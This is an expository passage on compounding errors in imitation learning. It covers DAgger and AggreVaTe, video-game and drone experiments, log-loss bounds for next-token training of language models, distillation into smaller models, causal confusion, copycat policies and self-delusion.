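In the last row, a single mistake ruins everything that follows, even if the expert takes over. Here u is as large as T, so uTε equals T²ε and the theoretical gain disappears. Once the learner is at the bottom of the cliff, no advice from the expert can get it back up. Swamy and colleagues proved that in some tasks of this kind, an error rate of κ in a single state causes a loss proportional to κT², whatever feedback the learner receives. To keep the total loss from growing faster than T, the learner would need an error rate that shrinks as the task gets longer.

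They contrast Cliff with a task called Loop, where the learner can slip into a state that no demonstration contains and keep making mistakes for the rest of the run, although the expert would get out in a single step. Correction helps most in a task like this, because the learner needs only a simple piece of advice. An agent that runs a badly worded search is in a similar position because it can search again, but deleting the only copy of a file is more like Cliff because the agent can't undo it.

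Recoverability also affects how many states the expert has to label. The 2024 paper *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* introduces a method called Stagger and shows that it needs significantly fewer labelled states than behaviour cloning, provided that the expert can recover from mistakes with little loss. This holds even though the paper assumes that the learner can copy the expert exactly.

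DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert equally, which can also backfire. In 2014, Ross and Bagnell gave the example of a car driving near a cliff. Once the car is in mid-air, matching the expert is easy because the expert would simply go straight. A learner that drives off the edge at once therefore agrees with the expert almost all the time, and DAgger may settle on that policy. Their method, AggreVaTe, avoids this by scoring each action by the total loss the expert would incur if it took over afterward.

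AggreVaTe has its own drawback when the expert is much more skilled than the learner. Suppose there are two roads to the goal, a short one along a cliff and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the short road without falling, so AggreVaTe trains the learner to choose it, even if no policy available to the learner can stay on that road. The learner then eventually goes over the edge.

### Tests in two video games

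Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game. Their track floats in space, and when a kart falls off, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A person demonstrated the steering with a joystick. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a steering command five times a second. Each of the 20 rounds added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

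More laps of expert driving did not improve behaviour cloning, which Bagnell says averaged three to four falls per lap. The extra laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after fifteen. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that produces a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

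This is strong evidence for the view because it rules out the usual other explanations for the learner's failure. The learner had enough data, since more of the same did not help. Bagnell reports that its error was similar on held-out and training images, so it was not just memorising the training images. DAgger used the same kind of linear formula and stayed on the track, so the formula was good enough. The two learners differed in which images the expert had labelled.

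In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of each move. The learner saw only a description of the area around Mario, his recent actions and his condition. Five times a second, it decided whether to press each of four buttons. Each round added 5,000 examples. Ross and colleagues measured the average distance Mario travelled in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

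Behaviour cloning again stopped improving as the demonstrations accumulated. Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so the demonstrations never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it. DAgger's early policies got stuck in the same way, but the planner labelled those states and later policies learned to jump.

The best DAgger setting, which halved the expert's share of control (β) every round, reached an average distance of 3,030 units. Handing full control to the learner after the first round gave 2,980. "A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" suggests that mixing in the expert helped a little because it freed Mario from obstacles during data collection. Without that help, the data contained many copies of the same stuck position. But too much help slowed learning. With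 β shrinking by only 10% per round, the policy was still improving when the experiment ended. DAgger also beat every SEARN setting tested.

The gain in the third test, on handwritten words, was much smaller. Of the learner's 154 inputs, 128 were the pixels of the current letter, which a mistake cannot change, and only 26 described its previous guess. In the games, a bad move changes almost everything the learner sees next. The three results suggest that correction helps more when the learner's actions determine more of the next state.

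### Flying through a forest

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) moved DAgger from simulation to a real drone, a cheap 420-gram quadcopter with a single forward-facing camera. The drone flew forward at a fixed speed while a linear controller set its sideways speed. The human pilot tended to avoid trees early, which made behaviour cloning difficult because most of the demonstrations showed straight flight with trees off to the side, and few showed the sharp turn needed when a tree was close and directly ahead.

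In an indoor arena with artificial trees, the team trained the controller on 11 arrangements of obstacles. After three rounds, the pilot no longer had to intervene in any of them. They then trained one controller in a park and another in dense forest, again with three rounds each. The average distances between failures were:

| | Park | Dense forest |
|---|---|---|
| Tree density | About 1 per 12 × 12 m | About 1 per 3 × 3 m |
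| Speed | About 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Drone, all failures | About 50 m | About 40 m |
| Drone, leaving out branches, leaves and trees outside the camera's view | About 120 m | About 120 m |
| Human pilot, all failures | No failure in over 220 m | About 80 m |

The drone flew half as far between failures as a human pilot did in the forest, and less than a quarter as far in the park. On these figures, Bagnell was generous when he later described it as nearly as effective as a human pilot.

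The drone flights are also weaker evidence than the kart experiment about what caused the improvement. After the first round, the drone sometimes hit large trees in plain view, and by the third it rarely did. But every round also added data, and the team compared the rounds with each other rather than with a controller trained on an equal amount of ordinary piloting. Progress was also uneven, with the second controller doing slightly worse than the first in the dense forest.

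Many of the remaining failures had little to do with missing corrections. In the park, 29% involved trees outside the camera's narrow view. Typically the drone dodged one tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding another. The controller had no memory of recent images, so its input lacked information needed to choose the right action. Another 32% involved branches and leaves, which the pilot also found hard to make out.

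### What the argument assumes

The algorithm needs an expert that can give the right action in any state the learner reaches. A planning program can do this easily, but the drone's pilot had trouble. His commands went into the dataset without moving the drone, so he couldn't feel their effect, and he tended to turn too hard. The controller learned to copy these exaggerated turns. Ross and colleagues added a line to his screen showing roughly where each command would have sent the drone.

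The pilot also reacted late when the drone turned unexpectedly, so he labeled the recordings afterwards at a third of the speed. He had to take over before a crash, so the dataset never included the most dangerous states. The guarantee still holds with these takeovers only if some available policy can stay within the safe region.

For reasons like these, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, consider live correction impractical in many settings. Bagnell is one of the authors. They divide imitation problems into three groups, according to whether the learner can copy the expert exactly and which states the expert visits:

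- In the easy group, some policy available to the learner matches the expert exactly. With enough data, the learner's error falls to zero and there is nothing left to compound. Behaviour cloning is sufficient.
- In the hard group, no available policy matches the expert, and the learner reaches states that the expert never visits. Growth with T²ε is then unavoidable in the worst case unless the expert can correct the learner.
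- In between, the learner can't match the expert, but the expert visits every state the learner will reach, if only rarely. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, behaviour cloning's extra cost is at most TCuε or T²ε, whichever is smaller. With a simulator to show where the learner goes, the existing demonstrations can be reweighted to match, and the authors bring the bound down to a multiple of Tε without asking the expert anything more.

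Spencer and colleagues suspect that the middle group is fairly common in practice, and that learners with a lot of data may rarely need to consult the expert again. This is a considerable concession, since one of them helped invent DAgger. They also found that behaviour cloning did very well on the simulated benchmarks then popular in imitation research, and they put those benchmarks in the easy group. Results on them are therefore weak evidence for or against compounding errors.

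The strong version of the view thus holds only if the learner cannot copy the expert perfectly. Bagnell considers this normal and thinks that assuming exact copying is far too strict. The learner may lack some of the expert's information, its training may stop short of the best solution, or its design may be too simple, as with a linear formula that steers from pixels. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) examines several such causes and how recorded demonstrations can help in those cases.

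Correction doesn't fix every mismatch. Swamy and colleagues simulated a drone whose expert sometimes passed a tree on the left and sometimes on the right. A policy trained with DAgger to come as close as possible to the expert's average action flew straight into the tree, and further corrections didn't change the average. A policy that gives a separate probability to each action, as a language model does, can represent both options without averaging them. Large language models are also far more flexible than the linear controllers in the kart and drone experiments, so they more plausibly belong in the easy group. Foster and colleagues' results for log loss, which remove the squared growth under certain conditions, assume that the learner is in that group.

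## The view that copying demonstrations is usually enough for text

In the quadratic bound T²ε, ε is the fraction of steps on which the learner disagrees with the expert. This average doesn't show how the mistakes are spread across demonstrations. Suppose a learner makes 100 mistakes when predicting the expert's actions in 100 demonstrations of 100 steps each, so ε is 1%. If every demonstration contains one mistake, the learner will probably slip on every run of its own. If all 100 fall in the same demonstration, it copies the other 99 perfectly. Since ε is the same in both cases, the bound has to cover the worse one. Foster and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how often the learner makes any mistake during a run.

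### From wrong steps to spoiled runs

The argument is simplest when every candidate policy always does the same thing in the same state, and one of the candidates is the expert's own policy. The second condition is called *realizability*. Training can then discard any candidate that disagrees with a demonstration even once. A candidate that makes a mistake in every run is discarded after the first demonstration, while one that makes a mistake in only 1% of runs may last for about a hundred demonstrations.

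In general, a candidate that goes wrong somewhere in a fraction q of runs survives n demonstrations with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−qn). If there are |Π| candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad survives is at most |Π|e^(−qn). Let δ be a small chance of failure that the developer is willing to accept. Setting |Π|e^(−qn) equal to δ and solving for q gives

q = log(|Π|/δ) / n

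With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ at 5%, q is about 0.17%. The number of steps doesn't appear in the formula.

This fraction is the same when the learner acts by itself, because the learner and the expert pass through the same states until their first disagreement. Mistakes may compound after that, so the argument assumes the worst for any run that contains a disagreement. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total reward, such a run loses at most R. The learner's *regret*, the amount by which its average total reward falls short of the expert's, is therefore at most Rq.

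Language models don't discard candidates in this way, because they give every token some probability. A model that gives each of 100 recorded tokens a probability of 0.99 would write the whole response only 37% of the time. Log loss, added up over the response, is the negative logarithm of this probability, so minimising it means choosing the model that makes the complete demonstrations most probable.

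Foster and colleagues turn this into a theorem using the squared Hellinger distance, D², between the learner's distribution over whole runs and the expert's. It is 0 when the two are identical and 2 when they have no runs in common. If realizability holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

If the expert is also deterministic, the regret is at most 4R·D². Together these give

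regret ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

With the same million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, and an answer graded 0 or 1, the learner's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, however long the answer is. A neural network has no convenient count of candidates, but Foster and colleagues show that for simple policies with d adjustable numbers, d roughly takes the place of log|Π|. For a model with billions of weights, the theorem is more useful for understanding how errors scale with length than for predicting their size.

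### What happens to the quadratic bound

The effect of length depends on whether the reward is sparse or dense and on whether the policy has separate weights for each step. In the table, a *sparse* reward, such as one point for a correct final answer, has a range R that doesn't grow with the task's length. A *dense* reward gives up to one point at every step, so R = T. Π_t is the set of candidates for step t alone, and the table leaves out constants and δ.

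| | Same weights at every step | Separate weights for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward | R · log\|Π\| / n | T · R · log\|Π_t\| / n |
| Dense reward | T · log\|Π\| / n | T² · log\|Π_t\| / n |

The bound grows with the square of T in only one cell of the table, where the learner has to learn T separate policies and can lose a point at each step. A language model uses the same weights for every token, so it belongs in the left-hand column. There, doubling the length of a task at most doubles the bound under dense rewards and doesn't increase it under sparse ones.

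An expert on call can't improve on the left-hand column in general. Foster and colleagues proved this for dense rewards using a task with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. In a task of that size, one run in n might start in an unusual state and stay there, and the two policies choose different actions in that state. The chance that none of the n demonstrations shows it is about 37%. The learner then has to guess, and a wrong guess loses a point at every step, so its average loss is proportional to T/n. DAgger doesn't help, because the learner's practice runs start in that state just as rarely as the demonstrations do.

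The guarantee also covers imperfect training. If the training loss ends up slightly above the lowest achievable, the regret rises by roughly R times the gap, again with no factor of T. But this gap is per demonstration, while developers usually report loss per token. A gap of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, at which point the guarantee no longer rules out any level of regret. For long outputs, the guarantee is therefore useful only if the per-token loss is extremely close to the best possible.

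### Experts that vary

People rarely write the same response twice, and a teacher model usually samples its tokens at random. For such an expert, Foster and colleagues obtain a weaker bound. Leaving out constants and δ again, it is

regret ≤ √(σ² · log|Π| / n) + R · log n · log|Π| / n

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its total reward. A writer's random choice between two synonyms adds nothing to σ² if both lead to equally good answers, but sometimes choosing a method that fails increases it.

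For an answer graded right or wrong, σ² is at most 1, so the bound on regret still doesn't depend on length. But halving the regret can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

With dense rewards, σ² can be as large as T², and the number of demonstrations needed to keep the total loss below a fixed amount can grow with the square of the length. No interactive method avoids this in general either. The number grows only linearly with T if no single action changes the expert's expected total reward by more than a fixed amount. This is a stricter form of recoverability because it also counts actions better than the expert's. So the strongest form of the result fits a teacher model that always writes its most probable token better than it fits human authors.

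### Where an expert on call still helps

Foster and colleagues still find that interaction helps when each step has its own weights, because DAgger's bound then contains the recoverability u in place of R. They also construct three kinds of task in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length.

One task has two steps. The expert chooses its first action by a complicated random rule. The second action is easy to learn and can repair a bad start. A learner with only recordings has to work out the complicated rule, which takes a great many demonstrations. With DAgger, the learner can start badly, ask the expert what to do next, and learn the repair from a handful of runs. In a similar task, the expert also reports how good each action would have been, as in AggreVaTe, which makes an otherwise hard problem easy. Adding the same scores to recorded demonstrations doesn't help.

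In the last of these tasks, one state reveals which of two possible experts the learner is copying, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits the state can find out at once. DAgger misses it because nothing in the algorithm sends the learner to states to gather information. The paper calls these examples somewhat contrived, but the two-step task resembles a real situation: it may be much easier for a model to learn to fix its own clumsy opening than to open like an expert.

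DAgger's successes with the kart and the drone are consistent with this. Those learners were linear formulas that could not match a human driver or pilot, so realizability failed, and they were trained with other losses. Foster and colleagues note that robotics papers reporting gains from interaction have typically not tested how much the choice of loss matters.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

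Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training learners on tasks whose length they could change. Each learner started from new random weights but had the same network design as its expert, which guaranteed realizability.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure walks to the right by moving its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots at enemies. The runs lasted from 50 to 500 steps, and the authors rescaled the rewards so that the expert scored about 1 at every length. On Walker2d the regret hardly changed with length, which means that the unscaled loss grew roughly in proportion to the length T rather than T². On BeamRider the regret fell slightly. The authors suspect that longer demonstrations helped simply by containing more examples.

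In the language experiment, the expert, a small six-layer version of GPT-2, had to complete a string of brackets such as "([" so that every bracket closed in the right order. The learner trained on the expert's completions and scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Regret did rise with length in this experiment when the number of demonstrations was fixed. The paper's introduction still describes performance on this task as "largely independent" of length, though it adds that the results are more nuanced.

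The paper's explanation is that longer strings are harder to complete, so the expert has to be more complicated and the learner needs more data to copy it. As evidence, the paper uses a rough measure of complexity, the logarithm of the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, which grows with length. In a simple driving game, both this measure and the regret grew much less. These results are consistent with the theorem, which compares lengths for a fixed set of candidates, but they limit what it guarantees in practice. Longer proofs are usually harder too, and a developer who sees more errors in longer outputs won't care much whether the cause is compounding or complexity.

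The experiments also say little about log loss itself. On Walker2d and the driving game, training with squared error did about as well.

### Why robots can do much worse

In the tasks that the theorem handles well, a learner can match the expert exactly. This is possible with tokens but almost never with a steering angle. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct tasks in which actions are real numbers and a smooth, simple learner can end up with an error that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, which means that the effect of any push dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it.

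"Simple" here means that the learner's action depends smoothly on the current state, apart from random noise that is the same in every state. Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's states. For any simple learner, there is a task on which the error in use over T steps is at least proportional to 1.05^T · ε, up to a ceiling. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. The limit applies to any method that learns from recordings alone, even one with access to the rewards.

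The proof confronts the learner with two systems that it can't tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and the learner's control u affects x. For one choice of the numbers in the construction, the next value of x is:

- System A: 1.5x + 0.75y + u
- System B: −0.875x + 0.75y + u

The relevant demonstrations all have x = 0. Both experts choose u = −0.75y there, which keeps x at zero, so the recordings look the same. They never show how the experts would correct a nonzero x. A's expert would also subtract 1.5x, B's expert would add 0.875x, and either correction would bring x straight back to zero.

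Close to x = 0, a smooth policy that has copied the demonstrations is approximately u = −0.75y + ax, for some number a. Each step then multiplies x by 1.5 + a in system A and by a − 0.875 in system B. For x to shrink, the multiplier must lie between −1 and 1. The two multipliers differ by 2.375, more than the width of that range, so no value of a makes x shrink in both systems. In at least one of them, the size of x grows by at least 18.75% at every step.

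If the learner did nothing, both systems would settle down. In system A, the 0.75y term eventually pulls x back. The learner fails because it correctly imitates the expert in the one direction it has seen, which cancels that term.

The initial displacement comes from another region of the state space, where the learner can only approximate the curve that the right action follows. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the difference from text with an even simpler problem. From n exact samples of a reasonably smooth curve, a learner can predict other points with an error of about 1/n, but the chance that a prediction is *exactly* right is zero. Under Foster and colleagues' argument, every run therefore counts as spoiled, and the bound gives no useful guarantee.

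If a language model writes the same tokens as the expert, its text is identical to the expert's, so there is no small error left to grow. A robot doesn't get the same protection from dividing a steering wheel's range into a fixed set of positions if the expert steers continuously, because the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

This is a worst case. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and Foster and colleagues saw no such growth there. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, and they find that more complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, do better on their construction. But in a simulation of their hard system, the cloned policy's error on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while its performance in use got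 worse, and random noise outperformed every learned policy. A roboticist who has seen this kind of failure has good reason to distrust plain copying, but the mechanism depends on actions that are slightly off, and a token can't be slightly off in this sense.

### Three regimes

Foster and colleagues' optimistic theorem and the quadratic bound are both correct, because they apply to different regimes, or groups of problems, in the classification by Spencer and colleagues. The quadratic bound describes the hard regime, while the theorem applies to the easy one, where the learner can match the expert. The theorem also shows how quickly the error falls in the easy regime with a limited number of demonstrations.

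The middle regime, which Spencer and colleagues call "Goldilocks", has the bound

extra cost ≤ min(TCuε, T²ε)

If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, an error rate of ε on the expert's states becomes at most Cε on the learner's states. Replacing ε with Cε in the theorem behind DAgger gives a bound of TCuε. For 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 3, this bound is 1.5 when C is 5. Once C passes about 33, the quadratic bound of 10 is lower.

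The benchmarks that Spencer and colleagues placed in the easy regime include seven simulated control tasks, on which they trained behaviour cloning with 25 demonstrations each:

| Task | Expert's average score | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 |
| Hopper | 3,554 | 3,258 |
| Walker2d | 5,496 | 5,349 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,487 | 4,605 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 |

Scores on the other two tasks, Acrobot and MountainCar, were also close. The gap was largest on Ant, but scores there varied so much that the difference may be chance. Walker2d is on this list, so Foster and colleagues got their good result on a task where copying was already known to work.

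Taken literally, the condition for the middle regime is hard for language models to meet. The state is the entire preceding text, and the learner's probability of reaching it is a product over all the tokens. If a model gives each token of some passage 1.1 times the expert's probability, then after 100 tokens it reaches that exact passage nearly 14,000 times as often as the expert does. C soon becomes too large for the bound to be useful. Text written by people does contain slips, corrections and second thoughts, and a model can treat similar passages alike, so having seen other people's corrections may still help it, but the bound doesn't capture that. Whether copying demonstrations is enough for text therefore depends mostly on whether the model is in the easy regime.

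### When a small model copies a large one

Realizability, the assumption that some available model matches the expert, is least plausible when a developer distils a powerful model into a much smaller one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), two of whom also proved the optimistic theorem, name this case in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They find that without realizability, errors from next-token training can grow with length again, even if one of the available models is very good, because training may not choose that one.

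In an invented example, a teacher has one fixed 100-token response for each prompt, and 1% of the prompts are hard. The student is so small that training can produce only two policies. One is a specialist that copies the easy responses perfectly but fails on the hard ones. The other is a generalist that gives each of the teacher's tokens slightly less than full probability.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
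|---|---|---|
| Probability of each correct token, easy prompts | 1 | 0.97 |
| Probability of each correct token, hard prompts | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Average log loss per response | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Responses copied without a mistake | 99% | 5% |

Training with log loss selects the generalist, which makes a mistake in 95% of its responses. The specialist does badly only on the few hard responses, but each one adds 460 to its loss, so its loss ends up higher than the generalist's. If a perfect student were available, its loss would be zero and training would select it instead. The elimination argument also fails without a perfect candidate, because every candidate eventually disagrees with some demonstration.

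Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this damage has a limit. Let W be the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and a candidate model's. For a fixed chance of failure, the trained model's squared Hellinger distance from the expert is at most about T log W times that of the best available model, plus a term that shrinks with more data. They also show that the factor of T can actually occur. If the best model's squared distance is 0.0001, its success rate is within 1 percentage point of the expert's. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the factor of T raises the squared distance to 0.1, which guarantees only that the success rate is within 32 points.

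Changing the loss doesn't remove the factor. In distillation the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, and mixing a little of them into the student's during training removes the dependence on W but not on T. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can have this dependence on T, including at least one interactive method from robotics. Their example for this broader result is extreme, because the best available model differs from the expert by only 2^(−T) and each step has its own weights. It is not known whether the barrier is as strict for larger mismatches.

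One method avoids the factor altogether. It compares each candidate with every rival on complete responses, and a single demonstration can count for at most one point either way, so a few severe failures can't decide the outcome. In the example, it would choose the specialist, given enough data. But comparing every possible pair of models is impractical for neural networks.

*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) argues that the growth Rohatgi and colleagues found is "a metric-induced artifact". It measures error by KL(P ‖ Q) over whole sequences, where P is the expert and Q the learner. Log loss minimises this divergence, which splits exactly into a sum over tokens. Measured this way, the error of next-token training is within a constant factor of the best available model's error at any length T. The error from having too few demonstrations does grow with T, but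 more data can reduce it.

The mathematics is right, but it doesn't guarantee correct answers. In the example, the generalist is the better model by KL divergence, at 3.0 against 4.6, yet nearly every response it gives contains an error. KL divergence limits how far the success rate can fall, but a value of 3.0 still allows a drop of 95 percentage points. The best achievable value is also a sum over tokens, so if the student can't get closer to the teacher than 0.01 per token, the total is 1 after 100 tokens and 10 after 1,000. Whether responses need to be copied perfectly depends on the task, since a misplaced synonym does no harm in a summary but one wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

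Foster and colleagues' experiments can't show how serious this is for real models, because their learners always had the same design as their experts. But the theory suggests that developers can check by comparing the student's log loss on new teacher responses with the teacher's own as the number of demonstrations grows. If the difference keeps shrinking towards zero, more demonstrations should help. If it levels off above zero, the student can't represent the teacher, at least with that training method, and the remaining difference has to be multiplied by the length of the response.

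A larger student can fix such a plateau only if size is the obstacle. Rohatgi and colleagues also count it as a failure of realizability when the expert acts on information that the student doesn't receive. If the expert's decision depended on a file the student has never seen, adding weights won't let the student copy it.

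## The view that the learner lacks information or copies the wrong cause

Sometimes a learner predicts the expert's actions accurately from a cue the expert did not use, as ALVINN did with the ditch beside the dirt road. In other cases the expert acted on information the learner never receives. Either way, the error on held-out demonstrations, which is the usual check, can be very low even though the policy fails in use.

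### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two driving policies. One receives a picture of the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so in nearly every recorded frame the light is on only if the driver is braking, and the first policy can get a very low training error by braking only when the light is on. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does. The second policy has to base its braking on the pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

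The paper calls this causal misidentification, or causal confusion. The policy treats an effect of the expert's action as its cause. A learner that does worse when it receives more information is showing the characteristic sign of this error.

To test this on real learners, the team trained two groups on five simulated tasks with the same network design and demonstrations, but gave only one group the previous action. In three Atari games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. In MountainCar, where a car has to get out of a valley, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, it was an extra input. Both groups predicted the expert's actions on held-out recordings almost perfectly. When performing the tasks themselves, the learners given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, they scored lower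 even though they had lower error on held-out recordings.

The team had added the misleading number on purpose. For a more natural case, the paper reprints results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's recent positions:

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving | 0.834 | 0.989 |
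| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but all three measures of driving got worse with history, while the prediction error improved.

Since recordings may not show which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues let the learner find out by acting. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs by hiding a random selection at each training step. They then ran it with different subsets and favoured those that earned the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes within tens of runs. In those two tasks, it also helped to ask an expert what to do in the states where different subsets led to the most disagreement about what to do. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper to reach similar rewards.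 Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games.

### The copycat and inertia problems

The most common misleading cue may be the learner's own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that waits at a red light and then drives off. Suppose the recording has ten frames a second, with 20 seconds of waiting and 20 of driving. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong in only one of the 400 frames, but when it drives the car, it never leaves the traffic light. It can do this without a record of its actions, because two successive camera frames show whether the car is moving.

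Engineers had known for years that a learner can copy the wrong cause. In his lecture slides, *Learning by Cheating*, Bagnell quotes a 2005 paper on an off-road robot, in which LeCun and colleagues warned that a network trained on several successive frames would copy its current rate of turn and drive in circles. A team at Waymo found that a policy might stop at a stop sign only if it was already slowing down. In 2019, Codevilla and colleagues named the *inertia problem*, in which a policy learns not to accelerate at low speed because a stopped car in the recordings nearly always stays stopped. The policy then has trouble starting again. Bagnell sees the same feedback in language models that repeat a phrase, since each repetition makes another more likely.

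Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots, each trained on the current and previous observations. They measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the nine before it. The network's error was about 8 times smaller for the cloned Hopper's actions than for the expert's, and almost 40 times smaller for a simulated humanoid. Across the six tasks, the clones whose actions had become most predictable also tended to earn the least reward. One walking robot fell over because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

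Their remedy needs only the recordings. A second network tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation, and training changes the representation to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action, so the policy can keep any information the two actions share. The method significantly improved performance on a range of tasks.

### Whether this is only covariate shift

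Spencer and colleagues reject the causal diagnosis. A confounder, strictly speaking, is a common cause that distorts the relation between two other variables, and they found none in these experiments because the learner could observe all the variables. Behaviour cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation and a learner flexible enough to match the expert.

In the brake-light example, every recorded stop includes a frame in which the driver starts to brake while the light is still off, and another in which the driver releases the brake while the light is still on. A policy that responds to the pedestrian gets these frames right, while one that relies on the light does not. The learner comes to rely on the light only if it has too few such frames or cannot represent the better rule. Its average error is small, but the errors fall on the few frames where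 the decision changes. Feedback then makes them worse, because a car that brakes by mistake turns on its own brake light and keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues therefore call the problem covariate shift driven by feedback.

The experiments partly support Spencer and colleagues, since some learners with the extra input did catch up when they received more demonstrations. But their reply doesn't cover two kinds of case. In the first, the recordings don't separate the competing cues, as on ALVINN's dirt road, where the ditch was always on the same side. In the second, which Spencer and colleagues concede, something the learner cannot observe influences both what it sees and what the expert does. Performance can then be poor even with unlimited data.

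Causal confusion remains "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem", according to Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They add a small correction module to a robot model with fixed weights. The module trains on moments when a human operator takes over, learning to predict the operator's action minus the robot model's action. They prove that if the module also receives the robot model's action as an input, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. The module can then cancel the model's action exactly, which discards the larger model's skill. Without that input, two hours of human data raised the success rate on a socket-insertion task from 10% to 53%.

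Their theorem doesn't refute Spencer and colleagues, though. Copying the operator from scratch would work with unlimited data and a large enough module. The harm comes from training a small module to do it with a handful of examples.

### How a model mistakes its own guess for evidence

Hidden information causes a further problem when the learner's earlier actions are part of its input. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

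The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize. If the model chooses the box itself, it picks at random and still predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. It treats its own guess as if someone who knew where the prize was had made it. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

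A small extension of their example shows what happens over several steps. Suppose the expert picks the right box only 90% of the time, at every turn, and opening a box gives a brief glimpse that is correct 80% of the time. The model opens box 1 and glimpses a frog. If it treats its choice as the expert's, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

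The model's choice was in fact a coin toss and says nothing about the prize. Using the glimpse alone, the probability is

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20

A model that imitates the expert's next move will therefore open box 1 again with a probability of 65%, when 26% would be right. If it does so and glimpses another frog, its probability for box 1 rises to 84%, although the two glimpses alone justify only 6%.

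The factors 0.9 and 0.1 cause the error. They are the expert's probabilities of choosing box 1 in the two possible situations, and they belong in the calculation only if the expert made the choice. In causal notation, the model computes P(θ | a, o) when it should compute P(θ | do(a), o), where θ is the prize's location, a the action, and o the observation, and "do" marks an action that did not depend on θ. More recordings of the expert do not help, because the model already predicts them as well as possible. The problem disappears if the model's observations show where the prize is.

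Bagnell's slides include a similar simulation with five doors, in which the expert knows the correct one. A policy cloned from a perfect expert chose the same wrong door 100 times in a row, because its training data contained no examples of trying a different door after a failure. When the expert erred 1% of the time, the data included such examples, and the clone switched to the correct door after one wrong attempt.

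But when the feedback was also wrong 5% of the time, the clone got stuck again, probably because a bad result in these recordings usually meant false feedback (0.99 × 0.05, or about 5% of choices) rather than a wrong door (0.01 × 0.95, or about 1%). Ignoring a bad result was sensible for the expert but a mistake for a learner that had guessed. DAgger found the correct door in all the runs shown, because the expert also labelled histories in which the earlier choices were the learner's guesses. This works only if the learner's observations eventually reveal the correct door. Bagnell notes that it fails when the learner has to explore deliberately, because an expert who already knows the answer never does so.

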